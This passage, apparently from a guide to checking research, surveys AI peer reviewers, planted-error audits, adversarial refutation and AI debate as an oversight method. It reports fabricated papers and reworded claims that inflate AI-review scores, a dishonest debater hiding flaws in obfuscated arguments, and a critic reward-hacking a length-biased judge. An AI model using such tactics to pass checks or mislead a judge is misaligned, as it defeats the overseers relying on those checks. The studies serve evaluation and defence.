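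Green badges could also mislead. Despite its name, the system would mostly do reproduction, so a green badge would mean that the regenerated output agreed with the paper. Brodeur and Barbarioli sometimes make the much stronger claim that the badge marks a robust finding. The papers in the 2024 experiment contained known errors, yet most of them could have earned a green badge for running the code. A label such as "same numbers from the same data" would be more accurate.

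## Using AI reviewers on finished papers

An AI reviewer reads a finished paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and usually gives it a score, much as a human peer reviewer would. It needs only the paper, whereas reproducing a result takes data and often hours of computing, so AI review is one of the least demanding checks to run on a large batch of papers. However, readers can easily mistake the score for evidence that a paper is correct.

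### How The AI Scientist's reviewer works

The reviewer that Lu and colleagues built for The AI Scientist runs on OpenAI's model o4-mini and copies the process of a machine learning conference:

1. *Input.* The model receives the paper as a PDF, with an instruction to act as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue.
2. *Rubric.* It also receives the official reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
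3. *Review.* It writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions. It scores soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and recommends acceptance or rejection.
4. *Repetition.* The system collects five independent reviews in this way.
5. *Decision.* The model then plays the area chair, the person who weighs the reviews at a conference, and makes a final decision based on all five.

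None of these steps runs the paper's code or opens its data. Using five reviews reduces random variation, but the reviews can all share the same mistake, as can repeated runs of one reproduction agent.

### Agreement with conference decisions

Lu and colleagues compared the AI reviewer's decisions with those of ICLR, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. They used one set of 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and another of papers from 2025, which the model can't have seen in training. The figures for human reviewers come from a NeurIPS 2021 experiment that sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees.

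| | Human committees | AI reviewer, 2017–2024 | AI reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Rejected papers that the reviewer accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that the reviewer rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. These shares are 83% and 48% for the AI reviewer in 2025, and 48% and 83% for the human committees. The averages are the same, but the errors differ. Human committees rejected about half of the papers that the other committee had accepted, while the AI reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected.

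Sakana AI, which led the work, announced that the reviewer "matches human performance". That is fair for balanced accuracy, but keeping bad papers out depends on the number of false acceptances. ICLR had accepted about 44% of the papers in the 2025 set. Out of 100 such papers, the AI reviewer would accept about 66, including 29 that the conference had rejected. A higher threshold would reduce false acceptances but also reject more of the papers that the conference accepted. Lu and colleagues also note that the comparison isn't exact because the human and AI figures come from different conferences.

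Even perfect agreement with a conference's decisions wouldn't show that an AI reviewer can recognise a correct paper. Conferences reject sound papers for being unoriginal, and they accept papers with mistakes that nobody noticed. An AI reviewer could learn what accepted papers look like and predict decisions well without checking any equations.

### Fabricated papers with accepting scores

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept papers about experiments that never took place. GPT-5 invented the data, drew figures from it and wrote the papers, using five tactics separately and together. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed each paper, and the researchers averaged their overall scores.

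They used 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions to set two acceptance thresholds. The stricter threshold, a score of 7, gave an acceptance rate closest to the conference's own 32%. The looser one was 6.67, and they estimated that papers scoring that high had at least an even chance of being accepted by people.

| Tactic in the fabricated papers | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
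|---|---|---|---|
| Claim very large improvements | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Choose favourable comparisons and leave out the uncertainty | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Add polished statistics and promise to release code | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| Polish the presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| Hide a gap in a proof | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| All five | 52% | 69% | 52% |

The often-quoted 82% is therefore the highest of twelve figures. The 67% beside it is arguably more striking, because it means fabricated papers with exaggerated results passed about twice as often as real submissions at the same threshold.

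The AI reviewers often gave papers accepting scores even when they raised integrity concerns about them. When o3 raised a concern, it still gave an accepting score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the tactic. For o4-mini, the share was between 50% and 100%, but it raised concerns about fewer than one paper in ten, so those percentages are based on only a few papers.

Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication didn't solve the problem. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, this instruction raised the share of papers with an integrity concern from 57% to 86%, but it also raised acceptances at the stricter threshold from 28% to 44%. When asked only whether a paper was fabricated, without a review, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. Jiang and colleagues recommend not accepting a paper with an integrity flag unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag,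 which would at least prevent a high score alone from getting a flagged paper accepted.

Newer models may be better than these older ones at spotting implausible results. But the reviewers saw only the papers, and a carefully written paper may contain no sign that its experiments never ran. Human reviewers with only the PDF would have the same problem, though the study didn't test any. A better model can't fully make up for missing files, which is why access to code and logs helped so much in the audits described earlier.

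### Rewording and AI-written text

A paper can also get higher scores from AI reviewers without any new results. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 submissions. Some rewrites changed one aspect of the presentation in one of two directions, for example by making the claims of novelty bolder or more cautious, and others combined several changes. The reviewers were Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

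Emphasising favourable comparisons already in the paper more strongly raised the overall score by 0.29 points on average, and by 0.93 in the most sensitive combination of rewriter, reviewer and prompt. More cautious claims of novelty lowered it by 0.35 on average and by up to 0.73. Fancier vocabulary made almost no difference. The average effects are modest, but they matter for papers near a threshold. Prompting the reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not make them consistently less sensitive to wording.

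The rewriting models had instructions to preserve the science, but software checked only things like citations, equations and code, so some rewrites may have changed the content slightly. Clear writing also deserves some credit. Neither point justifies marking authors down for caution about novelty, especially when that caution is accurate.

High scores for AI-written papers are weak evidence that AI reviewers favour text because an AI wrote it. BadScientist can't show whether they do, since its papers were fabricated as well as AI-written, and their acceptance rate varied a lot with the tactic. To measure such a preference, researchers would need to compare human and AI versions of the same work, or adjust carefully for quality. Liu and colleagues cite a quality-adjusted comparison by Sharma and others, and they distinguish favouritism towards AI authors from authors learning what reviewers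 reward.

### Which errors AI reviewers find

Planting a known error in a paper gives a much clearer test than comparing scores. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one deliberate error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The reviewing method from the second version of The AI Scientist, running on Qwen3.5-397B, listed the error as a weakness in 21% of all the papers, but in only 9% of those with an error in a finding. *ProReviewer*'s own system did slightly better, at 27% overall. It often overlooked inconsistent numbers or confused cause and effect, and it sometimes recorded an error in its working notes but left it out of the review.

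Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, which tested other reviewers on different errors. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. The errors were subtle, clear or blatant, and concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general issues such as contradictions between sections. The table shows seven of the twelve reviewers they tested. Skepthical is the team's own system, and OpenReviewer-8B is a small model trained on conference reviews.

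| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All, astrophysics | All, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 22% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% | 81% |
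| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% | 73% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% | 77% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

(The columns for separate error types are for astrophysics.)

Saying that an AI reviewer checked a paper means very little without naming the model and the prompt. Tools also helped only when the system used them. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, could write programs and download papers. On the astrophysics papers, it wrote 21 multi-line scripts with the detailed prompt and none with the one-sentence prompt, and it never downloaded a cited paper with either. Skepthical has to read the cited papers, which probably explains its lead on citations in astrophysics. That lead disappeared in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training already covered the literature.

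Most of the reviewers raised few clearly false alarms on unaltered copies of the papers. The exception was mathematics, where 30% of the frontier systems' flags were false in astrophysics papers and 67% were false in machine learning papers. These results are limited because AI models planted the errors and mostly judged whether the reviewers had found them, with a human check on only one paper. All the errors were also specific and easy to locate. Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers could catch missing controls or inadequate experiments, which can do more damage to a conclusion than a wrong sign.

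### The case for using them anyway

Li and colleagues spent $29,166 on 42,396 AI reviews and all the rewriting, or less than 70 cents per review. At that price, a journal can check every submission before any person reads it, and authors can fix mistakes before they submit.

Human review is also less reliable than it sounds. The NeurIPS committees disagreed about many papers, and the teams in the 2024 reproduction experiment missed most of the known errors. An AI reviewer at least applies the same instructions to every paper, and fatigue doesn't affect how it compares the abstract with the tables.

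Some evidence suggests AI reviewers find errors that people have missed. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics preprints, and only about three were clearly false according to the mostly automated adjudication. The rest were confirmed or ambiguous, so the papers' authors had probably overlooked some real problems. But Zubeldia and colleagues didn't ask human reviewers to check the same papers, so the study can't show how many of these problems peer review would have caught.

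This is a good reason to use AI reviewers to find specific faults that someone can confirm, but a much weaker reason to rely on the reviewers' scores, particularly once authors can run the same reviewer before they submit.

### When authors write for the reviewer

An AI science system can use a reviewer's score as a target. Kong and colleagues describe a system called ARIS that reportedly raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight by repeatedly reviewing and revising it. ARIS also ran more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims, so the paper may well have improved. But the score alone doesn't show whether the paper was better or just presented more persuasively. A system that tries many drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one will also benefit from luck.

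Liu and colleagues use game theory to study what happens when a whole field adapts in this way. In their model, authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, meant to get a good review, and exploratory research, meant to make a contribution that reviewers may not recognise. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and assessment by proxy, which relies on superficial signals such as polish and familiar structure. Both people and AI systems can use any of these four strategies.

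An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost of the research. In the main example, acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1 and exploratory work costs 0.2, where acceptance is worth 1. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and proxy reviewers do the reverse. The payoffs are then:

| | Careful review | Proxy review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented research | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |
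| Exploratory research | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |

If a share *y* of reviews are by proxy, the advantage of acceptance-oriented research is −0.1 + 0.4*y*. This is positive when *y* exceeds 25%, so authors start to switch to acceptance-oriented research while most reviews are still careful.

Reviewers save time by using proxies, and they save more when their workload is heavier. Acceptance-oriented research adds to that workload. In the example, if a share *x* of authors do such research, the advantage of proxy review is −0.2 + 0.4*x*, which is positive when *x* exceeds 50%.

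Both groups gradually copy whichever practice rewards them more. If *x* and *y* both start below their thresholds, the field moves towards exploratory research and careful review. If both start above, it moves towards acceptance-oriented research and proxy review. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the starting point and on which group adapts faster. Once the field has settled in the worse state, nobody gains by changing alone, because an author who explores gets rejected and a careful reviewer does extra work for no reward.

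The damage wouldn't show up in publication counts, because the field accepts 65% of papers in both states. If an acceptance-oriented paper, once accepted, has 0.6 times the scientific value of an accepted exploratory one, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39.

Faster production can also eliminate the better state. Suppose AI lets authors write two papers aimed at acceptance in the time it takes to write one exploratory paper. Even if every review is careful, the payoff for writing the two papers is 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, compared with 0.45 for exploring.

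Two remedies follow from the model. One is for an institution to pay for careful reviews of a random share *a* of papers. In the original example, exploring is then the better choice, even if all other reviews are by proxy, when −0.1 + 0.4(1 − *a*) is negative, which requires *a* to exceed 75%. The other is to reward each careful review by more than 0.2. A temporary reward can be enough if it lasts until the field has moved closer to the better state.

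These numbers are illustrative, so the 75% isn't a policy target. The result also depends on assumptions that may not hold: that careful reviewers favour exploratory work, that more acceptance-oriented work makes proxy review more tempting, and, in the main version, that the number of acceptances has no limit. If AI made careful checking easy enough, more submissions wouldn't push reviewers towards proxies, and the cycle would break. An AI reviewer that reliably finds errors could therefore help prevent the cycle, but one that rewards polish would make it worse.

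### Testing a reviewer before relying on it

A journal or research group can find out which kind of reviewer it has by running a small version of the planted-error studies:

1. *Choose sound papers.* Take recent papers from the relevant field that experts have checked carefully, preferably ones published after the model's training data ended. Keep a clean copy of each.
2. *Plant errors of several types.* Put only a few in each copy, and vary how obvious they are. *FLAWS* (2025) aims its errors at a paper's main claims, so that finding them matters. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) had to discard its first set of errors because they were too easy, and found that good ones required deleting text as well as changing it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) includes errors that a reader can detect only by looking at the figures.
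3. *Run the reviewer* on all the copies, with the same model, prompt and tools as in real use.
4. *Count detections.* The review has to identify the planted error. A general remark that the statistics need more detail doesn't count.
5. *Count false alarms* on the clean copies. A person should check each one, since even a published paper may contain a real error.
6. *Reword the papers and repeat.* Make the claims more confident without touching the errors. Li and colleagues measured the effect of wording on scores, so its effect on detection needs a separate test.

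Here are invented results for 40 papers, with 40 planted errors of each type:

| Error type | Found, original wording | Found, reworded | Clean papers with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers that contradict each other | 34 (85%) | 33 (83%) | 2 (5%) |
| Wrong equation | 26 (65%) | 25 (63%) | 12 (30%) |
| Citation that doesn't support the sentence | 12 (30%) | 11 (28%) | 2 (5%) |
| Missing control group | 14 (35%) | 6 (15%) | 4 (10%) |

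With the original wording, the reviewer detects 86 of the 160 errors (54%), but this average is a poor estimate for any of the four error types. The false pass rate, the share of errors that the reviewer misses, ranges from 15% for contradictory numbers to 70% for citations. For missing controls, it rises from 65% to 85% when only the wording is changed to sound more confident.

To interpret a real review, the checker also needs to know roughly how common each error is. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 submissions contain a wrong equation. The reviewer flags 65 of these and 270 (30%) of the other 900. Only about one flag in five is right, much as with the mismatches in the reproduction example. Of the 665 papers without a flag, 35 have a wrong equation, so a clean review lowers the chance of this error from 10% to about 5%.

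A clean review of a confidently written paper is almost no evidence that the paper has the controls it needs. If 100 out of 1,000 such papers are missing controls, the reviewer passes 85 of them and 810 of the 900 sound ones, so 9.5% of the papers that pass are flawed, compared with 10% before the review.

Forty errors of each type give only a rough estimate. The 85% for contradictory numbers, for example, has a 95% interval from about 71% to 93%. The test also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. It needs repeating whenever the model or prompt changes. The papers should stay private, because developers may otherwise tune their systems to pass the test. With these results, a journal could reasonably let the AI reviewer screen for contradictory numbers, but should have people check the experimental design of every paper.

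## Trying to refute a conclusion

An ordinary reviewer forms an overall opinion of a paper, while an attacker picks one sentence and looks for a result that would show it is false. For the invented study of 40 schools, a reviewer might write that the statistics are clear but the controls are weak, and give the paper a 6. An attacker would adjust the comparison for family income and report whether the difference in sick days disappears. Other people can rerun and dispute that calculation, which they can't do with a score.

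### The argument for adversarial experiments

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that AI agents make it necessary to try to refute conclusions. An agent that writes software can keep finding and fixing mistakes by running each version, but an agent that analyses a fixed dataset has no comparable test. It can repeatedly change the exclusions, the model and the covariates (the other variables it adjusts for), and each change adds another plausible story but no new evidence.

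They therefore want every claim from such work to come with the best attempt to refute it. Scientists used to have a reasonable excuse for skipping this, because a serious attempt took a lot of time. But if an agent can produce an analysis in very little time, it can also attack one that quickly.

To show how flexible analysis can be, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey. Agent A had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and Agent B had to find no association. Both succeeded. Agent A reported that symptom scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). Agent B reported that they were 0.0005 points higher for every additional 1 nmol/L (p = 0.855).

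The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the units differ. Per 10 nmol/L, B's estimate is +0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.050 to +0.060. This interval contains A's estimate of −0.045, so B's analysis can't rule out A's result. Much of the conflict also came from the prompts. They instructed A to use the survey's weights, which make the sample represent the population, and to adjust for things like income and education, but instructed B to leave out the weights and most of the adjustments. The experiment shows how easily someone can get the conclusion they want through prompting, but it is weaker evidence that agents would reach conflicting conclusions by themselves.

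It also exposes a weakness in the proposal. Agent B was in effect an attacker, and it made the association disappear by using a worse analysis. An attacker who can choose freely among analyses can p-hack in reverse. Suppose an effect is real and each test has an 85% chance of detecting it. If an attacker tests ten independent samples, the chance that at least one result is not significant is 1 − 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or about 80%. The attacker, like the author, therefore needs a fixed list of permitted analyses and a fixed rule for interpreting them, which nobody changes after seeing the results.

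POPPER, a system Huang and colleagues published in 2025, has a statistical safeguard against false positives. It tests a hypothesis in several ways, one after another, converts each p-value into an e-value (a number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect), and multiplies the e-values. If there is no effect, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the system decides after each test whether to continue. One standard conversion is *e* = 1/(2√*p*), so p-values of 0.01 and 0.04 give 5 × 2.5 = 12.5, which is below 20.

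According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER matched PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. But it only analyses existing databases, and a significant association in a database can lead it to infer a biological mechanism that doesn't exist. Fa and Culjak therefore want agents to design new experiments too, and would treat any agent's empirical result as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

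Requiring an experiment to test a claim is a sensible default for a correlation in a health survey, but it is too strict as a general rule. Nobody can experiment on Mercury's orbit, yet measurements of it counted against Newton's theory of gravity. It matters more whether the data could have contradicted the claim, and whether the analyst had seen the data before making it.

### Counterexamples to mathematical claims

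Mathematical claims are the easiest to refute decisively. A single counterexample disproves a statement about every object of some kind, and others can check that counterexample themselves.

Kevin Buzzard describes such a case in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). For his work on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he had two AI models, Fable and ChatGPT, write an exposition of a technical theory from classic papers. He sent the PDF to Logos, the developer of an AI tool he was trying out. Logos replied that one claim was false and gave an explicit counterexample. The models had misdescribed a standard construction, and Buzzard had missed the mistake when he read the text. The underlying theory was fine, so he corrected the PDF.

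Buzzard notes that a proof that an argument is wrong is much more powerful than a reader's remark that they don't quite follow it. With only the remark, Buzzard would have had to work out whether the problem was with the text or the reader.

The same month, OpenAI's model Sol answered a 60-year-old question from the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining any element with itself four times gives the identity. Sol found a group scheme of order 4, a geometric relative of such a group, for which this fails. Buzzard declined to read the 12-page PDF and asked for a Lean version, which Fable wrote within about four hours. He then confirmed in less than five minutes that the theorem used only Mathlib's concepts, that it stated that a counterexample exists, and that the proof compiled.

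Some counterexamples are much harder to check. In May 2026, ChatGPT disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The first Lean version came less than a week later, but it proved only that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem in number theory. A complete version took another month. Sol generated 1.2 million lines of code for it, compared with 1,076 lines for the group scheme.

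Failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for a claim. For example, someone trying to refute the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* could test every *n* from 0 to 39 and fail all 40 times. But *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41² and therefore not prime.

### Attacks on a claim about the world

One exception rarely refutes an empirical claim, so the checker has to decide in advance what would. For the claim that mechanical ventilation reduces sick days, the plan might look like this, if 0.6 days per pupil is the smallest reduction that anyone would care about:

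| Attack | Result that would count against the claim | What the claim's survival leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *Negative control.* Compare days lost to broken bones, which ventilation can't affect | Ventilated schools have fewer of these too, by a similar percentage | Biases that affect illness but not injuries |
| *Shuffled labels.* Assign the label "ventilated" to schools at random and rerun the analysis many times | More than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one | Whether something else about the ventilated schools explains the difference |
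| *All defensible analyses.* Vary the exclusions, covariates and models | Every analysis that adjusts for income rules out a reduction of 0.6 days | Variables that nobody measured |
| *Rival explanation.* If wealth is the cause, stomach infections should fall as much as colds | They do | Rivals that also predict fewer colds in particular |
| *Held-out data.* Test a region or school year that the author never saw | The new estimate rules out a reduction of 0.6 days | Biases that all regions and years share |

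A negative control works only if the suspected bias would show up in it. If richer schools have fewer colds but just as many broken bones, using broken bones as the control will show no bias even when wealth explains the whole difference in colds. Days lost to stomach infections may be a better choice, though ventilation could affect some of those. Checkers can use several controls, as long as they choose them before seeing the data.

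When shuffling labels, the checker should repeat the author's whole analysis on each shuffle, including any selection of results. If the author's script tested twelve outcomes and reported the one with the smallest p-value, the checker should do the same for every shuffle. Testing only the chosen outcome would hide how easily a search through twelve outcomes can produce a small p-value by chance.

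Shuffling also helps check machine learning results. If a model trained on shuffled labels still predicts them better than chance in supposedly separate test data, information has leaked. This can happen when a script selects the model's inputs using the whole dataset.

Held-out data lose their value if the agent can look at them and try again. The checker should keep the files where the agent can't read them and run the frozen analysis once. Holding out whole schools is also better than holding out random pupils, because pupils in the same school share a building, staff and record-keeping.

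### One effect, eight analyses

Running every combination of defensible choices is called a multiverse analysis, a term from a 2016 paper by Steegen and colleagues. Suppose the checker of the school study lists three choices before starting. The analysis can keep all 40 schools or drop three that have gaps in their attendance records. It can adjust for family income or not. And it can use ordinary regression or robust regression, which gives unusual schools less weight. That makes eight analyses, with these invented results:

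| Schools | Income adjustment | Regression | Reduction in sick days (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No | Ordinary | 1.2 (0.2 to 2.2) | 0.02 |
| 40 | No | Robust | 1.1 (0.2 to 2.0) | 0.02 |
| 37 | No | Ordinary | 1.3 (0.3 to 2.3) | 0.01 |
| 37 | No | Robust | 1.2 (0.2 to 2.2) | 0.01 |
| 40 | Yes | Ordinary | 0.5 (−0.5 to 1.5) | 0.32 |
| 40 | Yes | Robust | 0.4 (−0.5 to 1.3) | 0.39 |
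| 37 | Yes | Ordinary | 0.6 (−0.4 to 1.6) | 0.25 |
| 37 | Yes | Robust | 0.5 (−0.5 to 1.5) | 0.31 |

The top row is the published result. Four of the eight analyses are significant, but that count means little because they all use nearly the same data. A checker who added three more kinds of regression would change the count without learning much. The median reduction, 0.85 days, isn't useful either, because it falls in a gap between two groups of results.

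Dropping the three schools or changing the regression moves the estimate by only 0.1 days, but adjusting for income lowers it from about 1.2 days to about 0.5.

Whether to adjust for income depends on what causes what, so the data can't determine it. Family income probably affects both which schools have ventilation and how often their pupils are ill, so a causal claim about ventilation needs the adjustment. Adjusting for stale air in the classroom would be a mistake, because ventilation is supposed to work by removing it. An attacker who adjusted for it could hide a real effect.

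The claim isn't refuted under the plan's rule, because all four adjusted intervals include reductions well above 0.6 days. They also include zero, so these data don't support the claim that ventilation reduces sick days. The abstract's narrower statement, that schools with ventilation recorded fewer sick days, still holds.

### Debate before a judge

Two AI systems can also attack each other's answers in front of a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check directly. Each system states an answer to a question, and the two then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one system's gain is the other's loss.

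In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge has to consider only the line of argument that the debaters chose to contest, not everything about both places. This works if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim.

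A complexity argument shows how much a limited judge could decide in principle. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, and Bob disputes her answer. The judge can't count them all, but can test whether a single number is prime. Alice gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After about 30 such steps, only one number is left, and the judge tests it.

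The same approach extends to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long it takes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show that the judge needs to read very little. If Alice writes out a calculation with about a million logical steps and Bob points to a faulty one, the judge reads 20 bits to locate the step and three more to check it.

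These results assume that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge checks the last step correctly. The judge also needs access to the facts. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin.

A dishonest debater can exploit its opponent's limited computing power by splitting an easy question into many hard ones. The opponent then knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls such obfuscated arguments the primary way debate could fail.

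Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, suggest that the opponent should estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debater making the argument then has to identify an estimate that is wrong, and loses if neither side can locate a flaw. The price is that the method also rejects correct arguments that depend too delicately on many uncertain parts. (An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the co-authors found and fixed.)

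### What the experiments found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. The share of judges who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to 57.6% afterwards. Questioning a single AI adviser, assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement, didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

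The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but judges who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining the votes of several judges gave 62.5% accuracy. Among AI judges without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, described in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), accuracy after debate was 70.1% for people and 78.5% for AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

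Many of the early successes came from tasks in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Someone checking a proof or a script usually has the material already, which is closer to the set-up in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). A strong model solved programming or logic problems and argued for its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In some runs, a critic also told the judge whether it agreed with the answer, and why.

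The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, reducing the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. A single critique brought nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings can't establish a general rule, but one critique followed by a careful check of it takes little effort and is a reasonable place to start.

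Scientific questions are harder to judge when the evidence is expensive to collect. The researchers in these experiments knew the right answers, and in the programming and logic tasks the judge could in principle work them out. Suppose two AI systems debate the school study and narrow their disagreement to whether richer families are less likely to keep a mildly ill child at home. If nobody has surveyed the families, neither system can settle this by argument, and the judge should answer "undecided" because a verdict would reflect which system was more persuasive. The debate may still have been useful, because it identified a survey that would cost much less than a new study of schools.

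Many scientific conclusions also rest on several weak pieces of evidence, whereas a debate follows one line of argument. Refuting one of five pieces shouldn't overturn the conclusion, but a judge may think it does. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if that confidence is overstated. They add that this needs testing, since people often find such arguments hard to judge.

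### When the attack goes wrong

A critic rewarded for winning may invent objections. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In early runs, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. With the limit, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic, and it held up better as training continued. But a short limit can exclude a careful explanation of a real fault.

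A better safeguard is for the checker to require an artefact for each objection, such as a counterexample or a script that someone else can run. Public rubrics may also help, because an author can at least point out when an objection falls outside them. According to the Lean FRO, Tau Ceti, a collection of AI-written Lean mathematics, uses AI adversarial review against open rubrics. The checker should also count the attacker's false alarms on sound claims, as it would an AI reviewer's.

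An attacker may also share the author's blind spots. Fa and Culjak suggest that the agent that produced an analysis should also act as its critic. This is convenient, but an agent that counted school trips as sick days in its script may well see nothing wrong with that when it attacks the result. When two copies of one model debate, they may share a false assumption that neither challenges, so the judge never hears about it.

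Carro and colleagues found some evidence that variety helps. They had groups of seven AI judges read a debate and then discuss it. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in groups that mixed different models and personas, but accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, in groups of identical models. The study tested judges, not attackers, but the result is a reason to choose an attacker built on a different model from the author's. Different models can still make the same mistakes, a problem called correlated failure, which the next section covers.

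How much a failed attack supports a claim depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the claim were false, though people may take the failure as proof. The school result could pass the shuffle test even if wealth explained the whole difference, so passing is no evidence against that explanation. Data from a held-out region with only five schools would probably fail to rule out a 0.6-day reduction whether or not ventilation works. A report that "the claim survived five attacks" should therefore list the attacks, the faults each could have detected, and how large a fault had to be for the attack to detect it.

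## Combining checks and auditing results in bulk

A pass is good evidence for a claim only if a wrong claim would probably have failed. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, turns this into a number. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. After a pass,

odds after = odds before × (pass rate for true claims ÷ false pass rate).

### What a pass is worth

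In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 claims, 300 are right, and an AI reviewer accepts 95% of the right claims and 10% of the wrong ones. The odds that a claim is right start at 300/700, or 0.43. Acceptance multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, which gives 4.1, so an accepted claim has about an 80% chance of being right. Counting gives the same answer, since the reviewer accepts 285 right claims and 70 wrong ones, and 285 out of 355 is 80%.

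If another check has the same pass rates as the reviewer and its errors are unrelated to the reviewer's, passing it multiplies the odds that a claim is right by 9.5 again. About 271 right claims and 7 wrong ones pass both checks, which raises the chance that a passing claim is right to 97%. But if the second check accepts 60% of the wrong claims that the reviewer accepted, 42 wrong ones pass both and the chance is only 87%. In both cases, it would be accurate to report that "two checks, each with a 10% false pass rate, accepted the claim", even though the chance that the claim is right differs.

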